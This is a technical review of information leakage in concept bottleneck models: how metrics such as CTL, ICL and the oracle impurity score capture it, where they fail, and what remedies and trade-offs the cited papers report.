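- **Birds:** the usual photographs, with 112 concepts and 200 species.
- **HAM10K:** 6,498 images of skin lesions, with 18 concepts. The label is benign or malignant.

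The first three datasets came in two versions, one with strongly correlated concepts and one with weakly correlated or independent ones. For each dataset, the researchers jointly trained soft and logit models with six to nine values of λ, the weight on concept errors, and repeated each combination five times. This gave 60 models for each version of TabularToy and dSprites, and 70 for each version of 3dshapes. They then calculated the correlation of each leakage score, and of the oracle impurity score (OIS), with S_int.

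| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
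| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlated more strongly with S_int than OIS did on all eight datasets, by 0.02 to 0.55 (about 0.2 on average). ICL beat OIS on only five datasets, so the paper's claim that both scores systematically outperform OIS is too strong. CTL's correlation was statistically significant on every dataset, ICL's on five and OIS's on three. Even so, CTL's correlation of 0.49 on the skin lesion dataset accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in S_int.

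The results for hard models are another reason to prefer the new scores. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models, as they should be for models that pass on only 0s and 1s with few errors. But OIS was about as high for hard models as for soft and logit models that leaked substantially.

Parisini and colleagues also checked whether the scores rise under conditions that should encourage leakage. They counted one group of models as leakier than another if either CTL or ICL was clearly higher and the other was no lower. By this criterion, removing concepts (for example, keeping only 22 of the 112 bird concepts) increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Giving a linear label predictor a task that it couldn't solve from the true concepts did so in 7 of 9. These results are encouraging, although removing concepts also changes which concepts the scores are averaged over.

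### What the correlations leave open

Lowering λ increases leakage and makes the label predictor rely on it more. Any quantity that rises as λ falls will therefore correlate with S_int, whether or not it measures leakage. The correlations between CTL and S_int combine models with different values of λ, so they don't show how well CTL would rank models trained with the same λ.

Logit models can have a nonzero S_int without any leakage. Suppose a clean logit model on TabularToy outputs 5 for each concept that is present and −5 for each that is absent. Its label predictor adds the three logits and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero, which is always correct. If someone then replaces the logits with the true concept values, entered as 1s and 0s, an example with only one concept present has a sum of 1, and the model wrongly predicts "positive". Such examples make up 31% of the weakly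 correlated version of TabularToy, so S_int would be about 0.31.

Parisini and colleagues report an S_int of 0.301 for a logit model on this dataset and 0.000 for a soft model with the same λ. The logit model also had higher leakage scores, so it may well have leaked. But if they entered the true values as 0s and 1s, as their definition of S_int suggests, the change of scale alone could explain a gap of this size. Half of the models used to compute the correlations were logit models, and these tended to have higher leakage scores than soft models when λ was large. The change of scale could therefore make the correlations look stronger than they should.

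S_int can also be zero when leakage is total. In the fur-and-tail example, both label predictors can only guess the label when given the true concepts, so S_int is 0, although CTL is 1 for each concept. Parisini and colleagues accept that good performance under intervention doesn't rule out leakage. They also found that S_int can be near zero in concept embedding models that leak heavily, so they didn't use it to validate leakage measures for those models.

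### Information present and information used

CTL doesn't depend on what the label predictor does with a score. The synthetic benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* shows how much this matters.

The task was to classify images of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. The relevant concept set had 12 concepts, including six types of foot that appeared in the training images. Four other foot types appeared only in the test images, where 40% of the robots had them.

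To find out what the models used, the researchers rounded selected concept predictions to "present" or "absent". Rounding didn't change any of the models' answers, so any effect on label accuracy had to come from something other than the answers.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in label accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
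| Probabilistic model (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores are the same ones given earlier and come from a single random seed. The researchers intervened only on robots whose predicted label was sensitive to changes in the concepts, so the accuracy changes apply only to those robots.

The bottleneck model had some measured leakage but lost no accuracy after the intervention. Its label predictor was a logistic regression trained on the true concepts, so it could not have learned a hidden code. The change in accuracy was exactly zero, which also suggests that the predictor received rounded values even before the intervention.

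The large losses for the concept embedding and probabilistic models show that their label predictors used more than the rounded answers. This extra information wasn't necessarily harmful leakage. The size of the loss doesn't measure leakage, because rounding also removes real uncertainty about a concept and can give the label predictor unfamiliar inputs.

The energy-based model has near-zero scores because it predicts the label from the image. After an intervention, it predicts from the concept values instead, and that switch caused the 6-point drop. Retraining the model without any concept loss raised its accuracy before interventions by an average of 8 points over four runs.

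Information can also be present in a form that the label predictor can't use. For robots with new types of foot, all six foot concepts were false, so the correct concept values didn't show whether the feet were pointy or flat. Yet a classifier trained on the concept embedding model's vectors for these robots identified the foot shape with more than 99% accuracy. A classifier trained only on familiar types of foot reached just 30% to 90% on the new ones, depending on the run. The model's own label predictor had also learned only from familiar types, and its accuracy fell from 90–91% on those to 71–83% on the new ones. Using the first classifier to measure leakage would therefore have overstated how much of the information the label predictor could use.

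Leakage scores also depend on which part of the model they measure. When Parisini and colleagues strengthened concept supervision in concept embedding models, CTL and ICL fell for the concept probabilities, but the concept vectors carried more information about other concepts. The label predictor receives the vectors, so low scores for the probabilities would understate how much leaked information it receives.

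### A secret split between two scores

As shown earlier, CTL misses a label that two coin flips determine only in combination. ICL can miss it too, even when the concept scores that hide the flips are accurate. Suppose the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R is a random bit unrelated to Y, such as whether the animal faces left. Let S = R XOR Y, which is 1 when R and Y differ and 0 when they match. The encoder hides R in one concept score and S in another:

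- score 1 = 0.01 + 0.97 × C1 + 0.01 × R
- score 2 = 0.01 + 0.97 × C2 + 0.01 × S

The true concepts, C1 and C2, are independent of each other and of Y and R, and each is present half the time. Both scores always fall on the correct side of 0.5.

| R | Y | S | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Neither R nor S alone helps predict Y, so CTL is 0 for both concepts. All four combinations of R and S are equally common, so R and S share no information and ICL is also 0, even though together they leak 1 bit.

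ICL would detect some leakage if the labels were unbalanced. With Y = 1 in only 10% of examples, R and S would match 90% of the time, and ICL would be 0.27. Splitting the label over three scores prevents this detection. If the scores encode R₁, R₂ and R₁ XOR R₂ XOR Y, where R₁ and R₂ are separate coin flips, then no two scores share information with each other and no pair helps predict the label, however common each label is, but all three together still determine it.

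The conditional measure that Makonnen and colleagues proposed can detect the full bit, but only with a classifier that can learn the XOR rule. Logistic regression would stay at chance because neither score is related to the label on its own, so the best weights are zero.

Neural networks are unlikely to learn this exact code, because training proceeds in small steps and neither half of the code lowers the label loss without the other. Leaks that build up over many scores are more plausible. In the earlier example of a hundred hard concepts, each prediction carried only 0.03 bits about a balanced label, but counting the predictions revealed the label about 98% of the time. The average CTL in that example is 0.03, lower than the 0.0523 for the bottleneck model on robots.

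### Where accuracy on the bird photographs comes from

Besides testing existing models, Saralajew and colleagues trained a family of models on the bird photographs to find out which design choices let species information into the concept scores. They froze each model and trained a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores alone, so the probe's accuracy depended only on what the scores contained.

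The researchers varied how much of the image each feature could draw on. An ordinary network (ResNet50) combines evidence from most or all of the photograph, while a BagNet computes each feature from a small square patch. The researchers also varied whether concepts had separate layers or shared one, and whether the label loss trained the encoder. All models in this table learned from species-level annotations.

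| Image area per feature | Concept layers | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
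| Most or all of the image | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information comes from outside a local patch. They note that the probe's 42.8% is close to the 37.5% a classifier achieved using human annotations of each photograph. That comparison mixes two kinds of annotation, because the 42.8% comes from a model trained on species-level lists. When they trained the same design on annotations of each photograph, the probe reached only 25.2%.

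Smaller patches also made the concept predictions worse, so some of the species information that disappeared was probably legitimate. The effect of joint training is easier to interpret. It lowered concept accuracy by 20 points but raised the probe's accuracy by 12, so better concept predictions can't explain the increase.

The audit also examined whether models predict concepts from the correct body part, which leakage scores can't detect. For the model with 33-pixel patches, the researchers could find the exact patch that produced each concept score. When the model was trained on species-level annotations, that patch was near the correct body part for 80% of predictions about the head but only 18% of those about the body. With annotations of each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. The model trained on species-level annotations often used the head to predict concepts elsewhere on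 the bird.

If a model did this perfectly, its concept scores would equal the annotations, so CTL, ICL and OIS would all be zero even though the model predicted the wing colour without using the part of the image that shows the wing.

In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The label predictor responded to the missing evidence much more than the displayed probabilities did.

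### Does better concept detection go with less leakage?

Moreau and colleagues looked for a link between concept accuracy and leakage in N24News, a dataset that pairs news articles with images. They predicted each article's category from its abstract and image. A language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, proposed the concepts. Each concept's annotation was the sum of two similarity scores from pretrained models, one for the text and one for the image. A jointly trained bottleneck model with λ = 1 reached 98.1% label accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a similar network without a bottleneck.

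The concepts were divided into three groups by prediction error. CTL was significantly lower for concepts with medium or high accuracy than for those with low accuracy. CTL also had a strong positive correlation with ICL across concepts.

The link between accuracy and CTL could arise because the label loss moves some scores away from their annotations and towards the label, which raises both the prediction error and CTL. But poor annotations could produce the same pattern. If an automatic similarity score measures a concept badly, the predictions of a model that detects the concept better will differ from the annotations and may carry more information about the label, in which case CTL would count the improvement as leakage.

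The correlation between CTL and ICL comes partly from their formulas. Suppose two concepts are independent of each other and unrelated to a balanced label, and each concept's score encodes that concept and the label. CTL is then 1 for both. Because both scores encode the label, they share 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5 even though neither score encodes the other concept.

Other experiments show that high concept accuracy doesn't guarantee low leakage. In the TabularToy pair from Parisini and colleagues, the logit model predicted concepts slightly more accurately than the soft model (99.5% against 99.3%) but had higher CTL and ICL. On the bird images, the network that used most or all of the image had the most accurate concepts and also the most species information in its scores. The pattern in N24News therefore describes differences between concepts within one training set-up, and the model with the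 best concept accuracy won't reliably be the one that leaks least.

### Which score answers which question

CTL is the best-supported choice for comparing ordinary soft models, and its values for individual concepts help identify which concepts leak. Other questions need other measures, each of which can miss some leakage.

| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
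| Does one concept's score carry too much information about the label? | CTL for that concept | Information that appears only in combination with other scores |
| Does a score reveal another concept? | Information about the other true concept, minus what the true concepts share | Concepts that nobody annotated |
| Do two scores share too much information? | ICL | Shared label information or blur can look like information about the other concept |
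| Do all the scores together add label information to the true concepts? | The conditional measure from Makonnen and colleagues | Patterns the classifier can't learn, and any leak when the true concepts determine the label |
| Does the label predictor depend on more than the concept values? | Replacing scores with true values or rounded answers | Losses caused by unfamiliar inputs rather than leakage |
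| Does label information bypass the concept scores? | The model's accuracy minus that of a probe on its scores | A weak probe can make the gap look too large |
| Does a score depend on the right part of the image? | Blurring that part and comparing the effect with blurring another | Concepts that have no single location |

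## What reduces leakage, and at what cost?

Some remedies restrict what the label predictor receives, and others penalise extra information in the concept scores. A third group limits which concepts can affect which labels, and one method rejects unfamiliar images. If the concept set is incomplete, removing leakage usually lowers label accuracy.

### Hard concepts and independent training

Hard concepts can leak only through their errors, so accurate ones have neither task leakage nor inter-concept leakage. Independent training reduces leakage less, because it prevents the label predictor from learning a hidden code, but soft scores can still carry information about other concepts.

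Neither remedy needs extra annotation, but both can reduce label accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, soft models identified 70.8% of the birds when trained jointly and 63.9% when trained independently. Independent training also lowered their accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on a set of animal photographs (AwA2) and by 0.5 on a more varied set (aPY). Hard models identified about 65% of the birds with either kind of training.

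### Predicting concepts in sequence

Havasi and colleagues blamed part of this loss on encoders that predict each concept separately. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in order, using the image and the concepts already predicted:

log p(c | x) = Σ log p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

The blurred animal from earlier must have either fur or scales. The model first draws a value for fur, then gives scales a probability of 0.01 if that value is 1 and 0.99 if it is 0. The model therefore rarely predicts both or neither, and the label predictor still receives only 0s and 1s.

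Interventions need an extra step, because a person may correct a concept that comes late in the order. If someone sets scales to 1, the model weights each draw by the probability it had assigned to scales in that draw. Draws with fur get a weight of 0.01 and draws without fur get 0.99, so correcting scales also lowers the probability of fur from 0.5 to 0.01.

Predicting concepts in sequence helped on the hospital records as well as the birds. It raised the hard model's label accuracy on the records from 46.6% to 48.5%, slightly above the best soft model's 48.0%, and the share of examples with every concept predicted correctly from 38.7% to 41.0%.

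The main drawback is the extra computation. Havasi and colleagues report that a soft model took about 8 minutes to train on the hospital records, while the autoregressive model took about 58 minutes. On the bird data, the soft model took about 53 minutes and the autoregressive model about 4.6 hours. A mistake in an early concept prediction can also affect later ones, so the errors may still carry information about other concepts.

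### A separate path for missing information

Predicting concepts in sequence doesn't help when important concepts are missing. For this case, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of hidden concepts, each a 0 or 1 with no name or annotation. They used 20 hidden concepts for the hospital records and 100 for the birds.

The spare nodes that Mahinpei and colleagues tested barely reduced leakage, because training to lower the label loss could still encode extra information in the named scores. Havasi and colleagues avoid this by training the label predictor on the true named concepts instead of the predicted scores. Extra information in the named scores then never reaches the label predictor during training, so it can't lower the label loss.

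Users can also switch the side channel off. A small network then estimates the hidden concepts from the named ones, so the label prediction depends only on the named concepts. Comparing the two modes estimates how complete the concept set is. Suppose the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the average label loss is 0.1 bits with the side channel and 0.6 bits without it. The model gains 0.9 bits about the label with the side channel and 0.4 bits without it, so the completeness score is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

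The side channel compensated for the missing concepts, but when it was on, the named concepts no longer fully explained the predictions. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) regard unrestricted information flow through such a channel as leakage in itself.

Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel might encode the label and make interventions useless. Havasi and colleagues found no sign of this on the hospital records, where interventions worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On the bird data, interventions worked less well only when very few groups of concepts were involved. Still, nothing in the training objective stops a hidden concept from duplicating a named one. If a hidden concept also recorded fur, correcting the named fur concept would leave the hidden copy unchanged.

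### Penalising information beyond the concept

The methods above control what reaches the label predictor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* instead changes the representation, penalising any departure from the minimality condition, I(Z; X | C) = 0, for each concept C and its representation Z.

The penalty can't be calculated directly, so the paper derives an upper bound:

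1. The encoder sees only the image, so I(Z; X | C) is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p(z | x) and p(z | c). KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first distribution describes the scores for one image, and the second describes the scores for all images with the same concept value.
2. The second distribution is hard to calculate during training, so a simpler distribution, q(z | c), replaces it.
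3. This replacement adds the average KL divergence between p(z | c) and q(z | c), which is never negative. The new penalty is therefore at least as large as I(Z; X | C), and lowering it lowers the limit on the extra information.
4. If both p(z | x) and q(z | c) are normal distributions with standard deviation σ, the penalty for one image is (f(x) − g(c))² / (2σ²), where f(x) is the average score for the image and g(c) is the target for its concept value.

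For a binary concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and σ is 1. The penalty therefore pushes the average fur score towards 3 for every furry animal, whether it is a cat or a dog.

This limits both kinds of leakage. For a label Y,

I(Z; Y) − I(C; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y | C) ≤ I(Z; X | C) ≤ average penalty.

The left-hand side is task leakage. The first inequality holds because Z and C together carry at least as much information about the label as Z alone. The second is the data-processing inequality, which applies because Z can carry information about the label only through the image. Replacing Y with another concept gives the same limit on inter-concept leakage. If the noise in each score is independent, the sum of the penalties over all concepts also limits the information the scores carry jointly, including information that can be recovered only by combining two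 scores.

Suppose the average fur score is 3.1 for cats and 2.9 for dogs. The penalty is 0.005 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, so the score can leak at most 0.007 bits about the species. To identify the species from this score 98% of the time, the averages would have to be about 5.05 and 0.95. The penalty would then be 2.1 nats, but knowing the species can lower the label loss by at most 0.69 nats.

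The noise is essential when the encoder is uncertain. If a concept has probability p, the penalty is lowest when the average score is 3 × (2p − 1). In the earlier tail example, a clearly visible tail would get an average score of 3, and a tail with a probability of 95% would get 2.7. Without noise, these scores would carry the same 0.28 bits about the species as before. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces this to about 0.006 bits. If the model used the average scores without noise at test time, the information would be available again.

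### Results with the minimality penalty

To test the penalty, the researchers left out factors that help determine the label. In MPI3D, a set of images of objects held by a robotic arm, the label was the object's shape and the missing factor was its horizontal position. For the birds, they kept 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes and left out 15. They then used two classifiers to estimate how much of the uncertainty about the missing factors the representation removed, beyond what the true concepts already removed.

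| Model | Robotic arm: leaked share | Robotic arm: label accuracy | Birds: leaked share | Birds: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Low penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the robotic-arm images, the high penalty removed all the measured leakage, but label accuracy fell to about a quarter. The hard autoregressive model was about as inaccurate, so this accuracy is probably close to the best the named concepts allow. The hard model's leaked share looks high because the classifiers were applied to its representation before it was converted to 0s and 1s, so they had information that the label predictor never received.

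The evidence from the bird data is weaker, because the penalty reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4% and each figure had a reported variation of about 1 percentage point. Concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. The penalty worked better on information irrelevant to the label. In the robotic-arm images, an ordinary bottleneck model kept 7.4% of the information about vertical position, and the penalty removed all of it at every strength.

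The strength of the penalty may explain some of this difference. Leaking one nat can lower the label loss by at most one nat, so leakage should increase the total loss once the penalty's weight, γ, exceeds 1. The bird experiments used weights of only 0.05 to 0.3. However, some leakage remained on the robotic-arm images at a weight of 3, so the trained models don't follow this calculation exactly.

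The method needs no extra annotation, but users have to choose γ without being able to measure how much still leaks, because real datasets have no annotations for the missing factors. The paper suggests using the oracle impurity score as a guide. Across models, its rank correlation with measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the dataset.

The fixed targets also make interventions simpler, because a person can set a score to 3 or −3 instead of relying on percentiles. On the datasets where concepts were informative, models with a low or medium penalty generally responded best to interventions, except on AwA2, where all the models leaked little and performed almost equally well.

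### Penalising all information about the image

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a similar name for a different penalty. If Ĉ is the predicted concept representation and Z now stands for the hidden features that produce it, the training objective is to maximise

I(Z; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β I(X; Ĉ).

The last term penalises all information about the image, including information about the concept itself:

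I(X; Ĉ) = I(C; Ĉ) + I(X; Ĉ | C).

Only the second part is excess information. In the earlier four-value score, 1 bit describes the concept C1 and 1 bit describes C2. The penalty is 2β and applies equally to both bits, so other parts of the objective have to preserve the bit about C1.

This penalty also doesn't prevent task leakage. With β set to 0.5, as the researchers had it, leaking 1 bit about the label adds 1 to I(Ĉ; Y) but only 0.5 to the penalty, so leaking still improves the objective.

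The penalty has two versions, one that estimates I(X; Ĉ) directly and one that uses a bound. For the jointly trained soft model on the birds, the bounded version reduced the oracle impurity score from 4.7% to 2.0%. Label accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% and concept accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1%. With the half of the concepts that best predicted the label removed, the bounded version reduced impurity from 16.3% to 13.3%. The penalty made almost no difference to impurity in independently trained hard models.

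These scores measure inter-concept leakage and also fall when a representation predicts its own concept better, so they don't show that task leakage decreased. It's also unclear why the scores improved. The penalty should reduce the information a model keeps about the image, but models trained with it kept more than the ordinary bottleneck models did. The paper suggests that ordinary models discard useful information, while the penalty helps them to select it. Tests of six values of β were inconclusive.

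### Restricting which concepts matter

Leakage can also arise because every concept score can influence every label. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a graph to limit which concepts can influence which labels. An expert can supply the graph, or an algorithm can discover it. In their graph for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images with ten classes, "tops" is evidence for "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", but not for "trousers". The model sets all connections outside the graph to zero. It can also restrict which internal features feed each concept, and apply a softmax function to mutually exclusive concepts so that raising one score lowers the others.

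The restrictions were tested with eight concepts that couldn't identify every class. A predictor given the true concepts was right 60% of the time, and surplus accuracy is any accuracy above that.

| Restrictions | Label accuracy | Surplus over true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts only | 90.3% | 30.3 points |
| Between concepts, with exclusive concepts competing | 67.6% | 7.6 points |
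| Between concepts and labels only | 57.3% | 0 |

Restricting which concepts connect to each label removed the surplus, but it can't stop a permitted concept from carrying extra information. If the encoder gave "tops" a score of 0.99 for T-shirts and 0.95 for shirts, the label predictor could still distinguish them. In the fur-and-tail example, both concepts are reasonable evidence for both animals, so the graph would remove no connections. The method therefore targets only some forms of task leakage.

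It gives even less protection against inter-concept leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues found low correlations between the internal features of unrelated concepts. But a learned layer computes all these features from the same image representation, so they could still share information that correlation doesn't measure.

The method requires knowing which concepts are relevant to which classes. On the bird data, its label accuracy was lower than an ordinary bottleneck's (71.1% versus 73.8%), but its concept accuracy was higher (85.7% versus 80.9%). Training took 1 to 2.4 times as long as for an ordinary bottleneck, compared with 3 to 14 times for an autoregressive model.

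An optional side channel restored label accuracy on the incomplete clothing task to 92.4%, almost the same as a network without concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues switched the whole channel off at random during training to keep the model from relying on it too much. The concepts could identify trousers and dresses, and the channel's output was nearly constant for these. Its output varied for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts could not identify.

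### Non-linear concept encoders

Some recent models don't depend on their concepts at all. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines models that compute concept scores linearly from image features and predict labels linearly from those scores. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the model can make the same predictions whatever the concepts are called. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, such models reached more than 85% accuracy even when the concepts were random strings.

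One proposed solution is to add a non-linear step to the concept encoder. With this step, accuracy fell from 85.5% to about 60% when random words replaced the relevant concepts. Guessing would give 1%, so much of the label information still passed through the meaningless concepts.

With relevant concepts, the non-linear model was initially 82.3% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a classifier trained directly on the image features. Training the model's label predictor to imitate that classifier raised accuracy to 85.5%. The concept encoder was already fixed, so imitation couldn't add information to the concept scores, but it could teach the label predictor to use more of the information they already contained. Tapli and colleagues say that leakage in these models needs further study.

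### GlanceNets

GlanceNets are designed to make the representation aligned in the strict sense. They are based on a variational autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a distribution over a small set of variables and then reconstructs the image from them. Marconato and colleagues divide these variables into named concepts and unnamed variables. The named ones are trained with annotations, and the label predictor uses only these. The unnamed ones are used only for reconstruction, so they can store other details of the image without passing them to the label predictor.

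A further penalty keeps the variables close to a typical pattern for each class. This limits I(Z; X | Y), the information the variables carry about the image beyond its class, by the same argument as for the minimality penalty. It doesn't penalise information about the class itself, so a fur variable could still have different values for cats and dogs, and only the concept annotations could prevent this.

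Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary bottleneck models on three datasets, annotating between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons, as measured by linear DCI, and had similar label accuracy in 14. Annotating 1% of the images was enough for good alignment on two datasets of artificial images, but both kinds of model did badly at 1% on photographs of celebrities.

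Better alignment didn't prevent leakage on unfamiliar images, so GlanceNets also reject them. The model sets its limits so that about 95% of the training images pass, which means it can also reject some ordinary images. Someone else has to classify every image it rejects. Rejection stops task leakage and inter-concept leakage from affecting the answer for a rejected image, but it doesn't remove the information from the representation.

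In their later paper, Marconato and colleagues list two other drawbacks of GlanceNets. The models align their variables with the factors that generated the data, which may differ from the concepts a person uses. The models also require a moderate number of annotations, and how best to obtain these from people remains an open problem.

### How missing concepts affect the cost

Kalampalikis and colleagues ran the clothing task with an incomplete concept set and with a complete one that added three concepts about the season in which people wear each item. Comparing the two shows how much of the accuracy loss comes from missing concepts.

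| Model | Label accuracy, 8 concepts | Label accuracy, 11 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary soft bottleneck | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Hard autoregressive | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Restricted connections, no side channel | 57.1% | 92.3% |

With eight annotated concepts, the two models designed to limit leakage were more than 30 points less accurate than the ordinary bottleneck. With eleven, the autoregressive model was only 1.3 points behind, and the model with restricted connections was slightly ahead.

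Adding concepts is harder when nobody knows which ones are missing, and it doesn't guarantee concept scores free of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found inter-concept leakage even with a complete set of concepts, so the minimality penalty may still help after the missing concepts are added.

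## Is leakage always harmful?

Leakage isn't always harmful. A model that uses information from outside its concepts can predict labels far more accurately and still improve when people correct its concepts. But its concepts then explain only part of a prediction, and correcting some of them can make predictions slightly worse.

### The case against leakage

In the biopsy model that Parisini and colleagues imagined, the tumour-grade score may also encode whether the cancer has spread. If it does, a clinician can't properly check a treatment recommendation, because one of the reasons for it doesn't appear among the concepts.

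The clinician can't safely correct the grade either. Suppose the grade score for a high-grade tumour is 0.99 if the cancer has spread and 0.98 if it hasn't, and the label predictor adds chemotherapy at 0.99 or above. A patient has a high-grade tumour that hasn't spread, but the encoder mistakes it for low-grade and outputs 0.01. The clinician sets the score to 1, which is correct for the grade, but the model then recommends chemotherapy as if the cancer had spread.

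Leaked information can also become unreliable when the data change. In the fur-and-tail example, suppose a new camera lowers every fur score by 0.05. Cats now get 0.87 for fur and 0.88 for tail, so the model's predicted probability that they are cats falls from 0.98 to 0.27. The model now classifies every animal as a dog, although all its concept predictions are still on the correct side of 0.5.

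Parisini and colleagues also cite evidence that leakage makes it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker influence predictions. If a concept set is so incomplete that even a complex label predictor does badly with the true concepts, and no further annotations are available, they conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based model with that dataset.

### The argument for allowing leakage

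Espinosa Zarlenga replies that banning leakage would make concept-based models impractical for most real tasks, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. Using foundation models to propose and annotate concepts doesn't solve this. The resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concepts omit something useful. The approach also requires a foundation model with knowledge of the field, and concepts that people can put into words.

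He assumes, citing user studies, that users won't accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability. An accurate model then needs the information about the label that the input contains beyond the concepts, I(Y; X | C). A pure representation of the concepts can't supply this, so some information has to leak.

He accepts that leakage can do harm, but argues that it doesn't have to make a model less interpretable or less responsive to interventions. He calls the acceptable kind "benign leakage".

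### Sufficiency and localisation

The definition of benign leakage divides the representation of each concept i into two parts. An intervention changes C̄ᵢ, the part that represents the concept, and leaves the residual Rᵢ alone. R stands for all the residuals together, C₋ᵢ for the true values of all the other concepts, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for their representations. Leakage is benign if two conditions approximately hold:

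- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain all the label information that the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention changes adds as much label information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of stripes and horns, and "stripes" is the only annotated concept. The stripes score is always correct. If the residual records only horns, it supplies the 1 bit about species that the concept lacks, and the stripes score supplies the other 1 bit, so both conditions hold.

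If the residual records stripes as well as horns, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails, because the stripes score adds 0 bits to what the residual already contains. A label predictor could ignore the stripes score, and correcting that score would then not change the predicted label.

The leak in the fur-and-tail model isn't benign, because it fails the sufficiency condition. All the information about the species is in the scores, so setting both scores to 1 erases it.

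Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the two conditions don't guarantee useful interventions. The conditions describe only the representation, and a label predictor may use a well-localised concept poorly.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term L_int, weighted by λ_int, to the joint training objective. L_int is the label loss computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value and leaving the residuals unchanged.

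Under ideal conditions, minimising L_int achieves sufficiency:

1. After the intervention, the label predictor receives C and R. If it is flexible enough, its lowest possible cross-entropy loss is H(Y | C, R).
2. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).
3. Training can't change H(Y | C), so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y; R | C).
4. By the data-processing inequality, I(Y; R | C) can't exceed I(Y; X | C). The closer it gets to this limit, the closer the model is to sufficiency.

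The calculation needs only one more pass through the label predictor. For a concept embedding model, it increased training time by about 10%.

The loss doesn't enforce localisation. In the four-species example, L_int can reach zero whether the residual records only horns or both horns and stripes. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks optimising localisation directly is "likely intractable" for large representations, but he expects localisation to arise anyway because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. The intervention already supplies the true value of stripes, so copying stripes into the residual makes the solution more complex without reducing L_int.

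### The test on bird photographs

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs, using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model had 22 concept scores and 500 extra activations with no names or annotations. This design was a larger version of the spare-node design that Mahinpei and colleagues had tested. He trained the model with λ_int = 5 and compared it with an independently trained soft model that had only the 22 scores.

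| Model | Label accuracy | Concept ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky, 500 extra activations | 73.3% | 93.7% |
| Independent | 47.6% | 93.9% |

The leaky model was 26 percentage points more accurate, and its concept predictions were almost as good. It also became more accurate as he replaced more of its concept predictions with their true values. After several replacements, it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts correct.

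Without L_int, the same design, a jointly trained logit model, and a concept embedding model trained without random interventions all barely responded to interventions. Adding L_int made all three responsive. Concept embedding models trained with random interventions already responded well, which Espinosa Zarlenga explains by treating random interventions as an approximate version of L_int.

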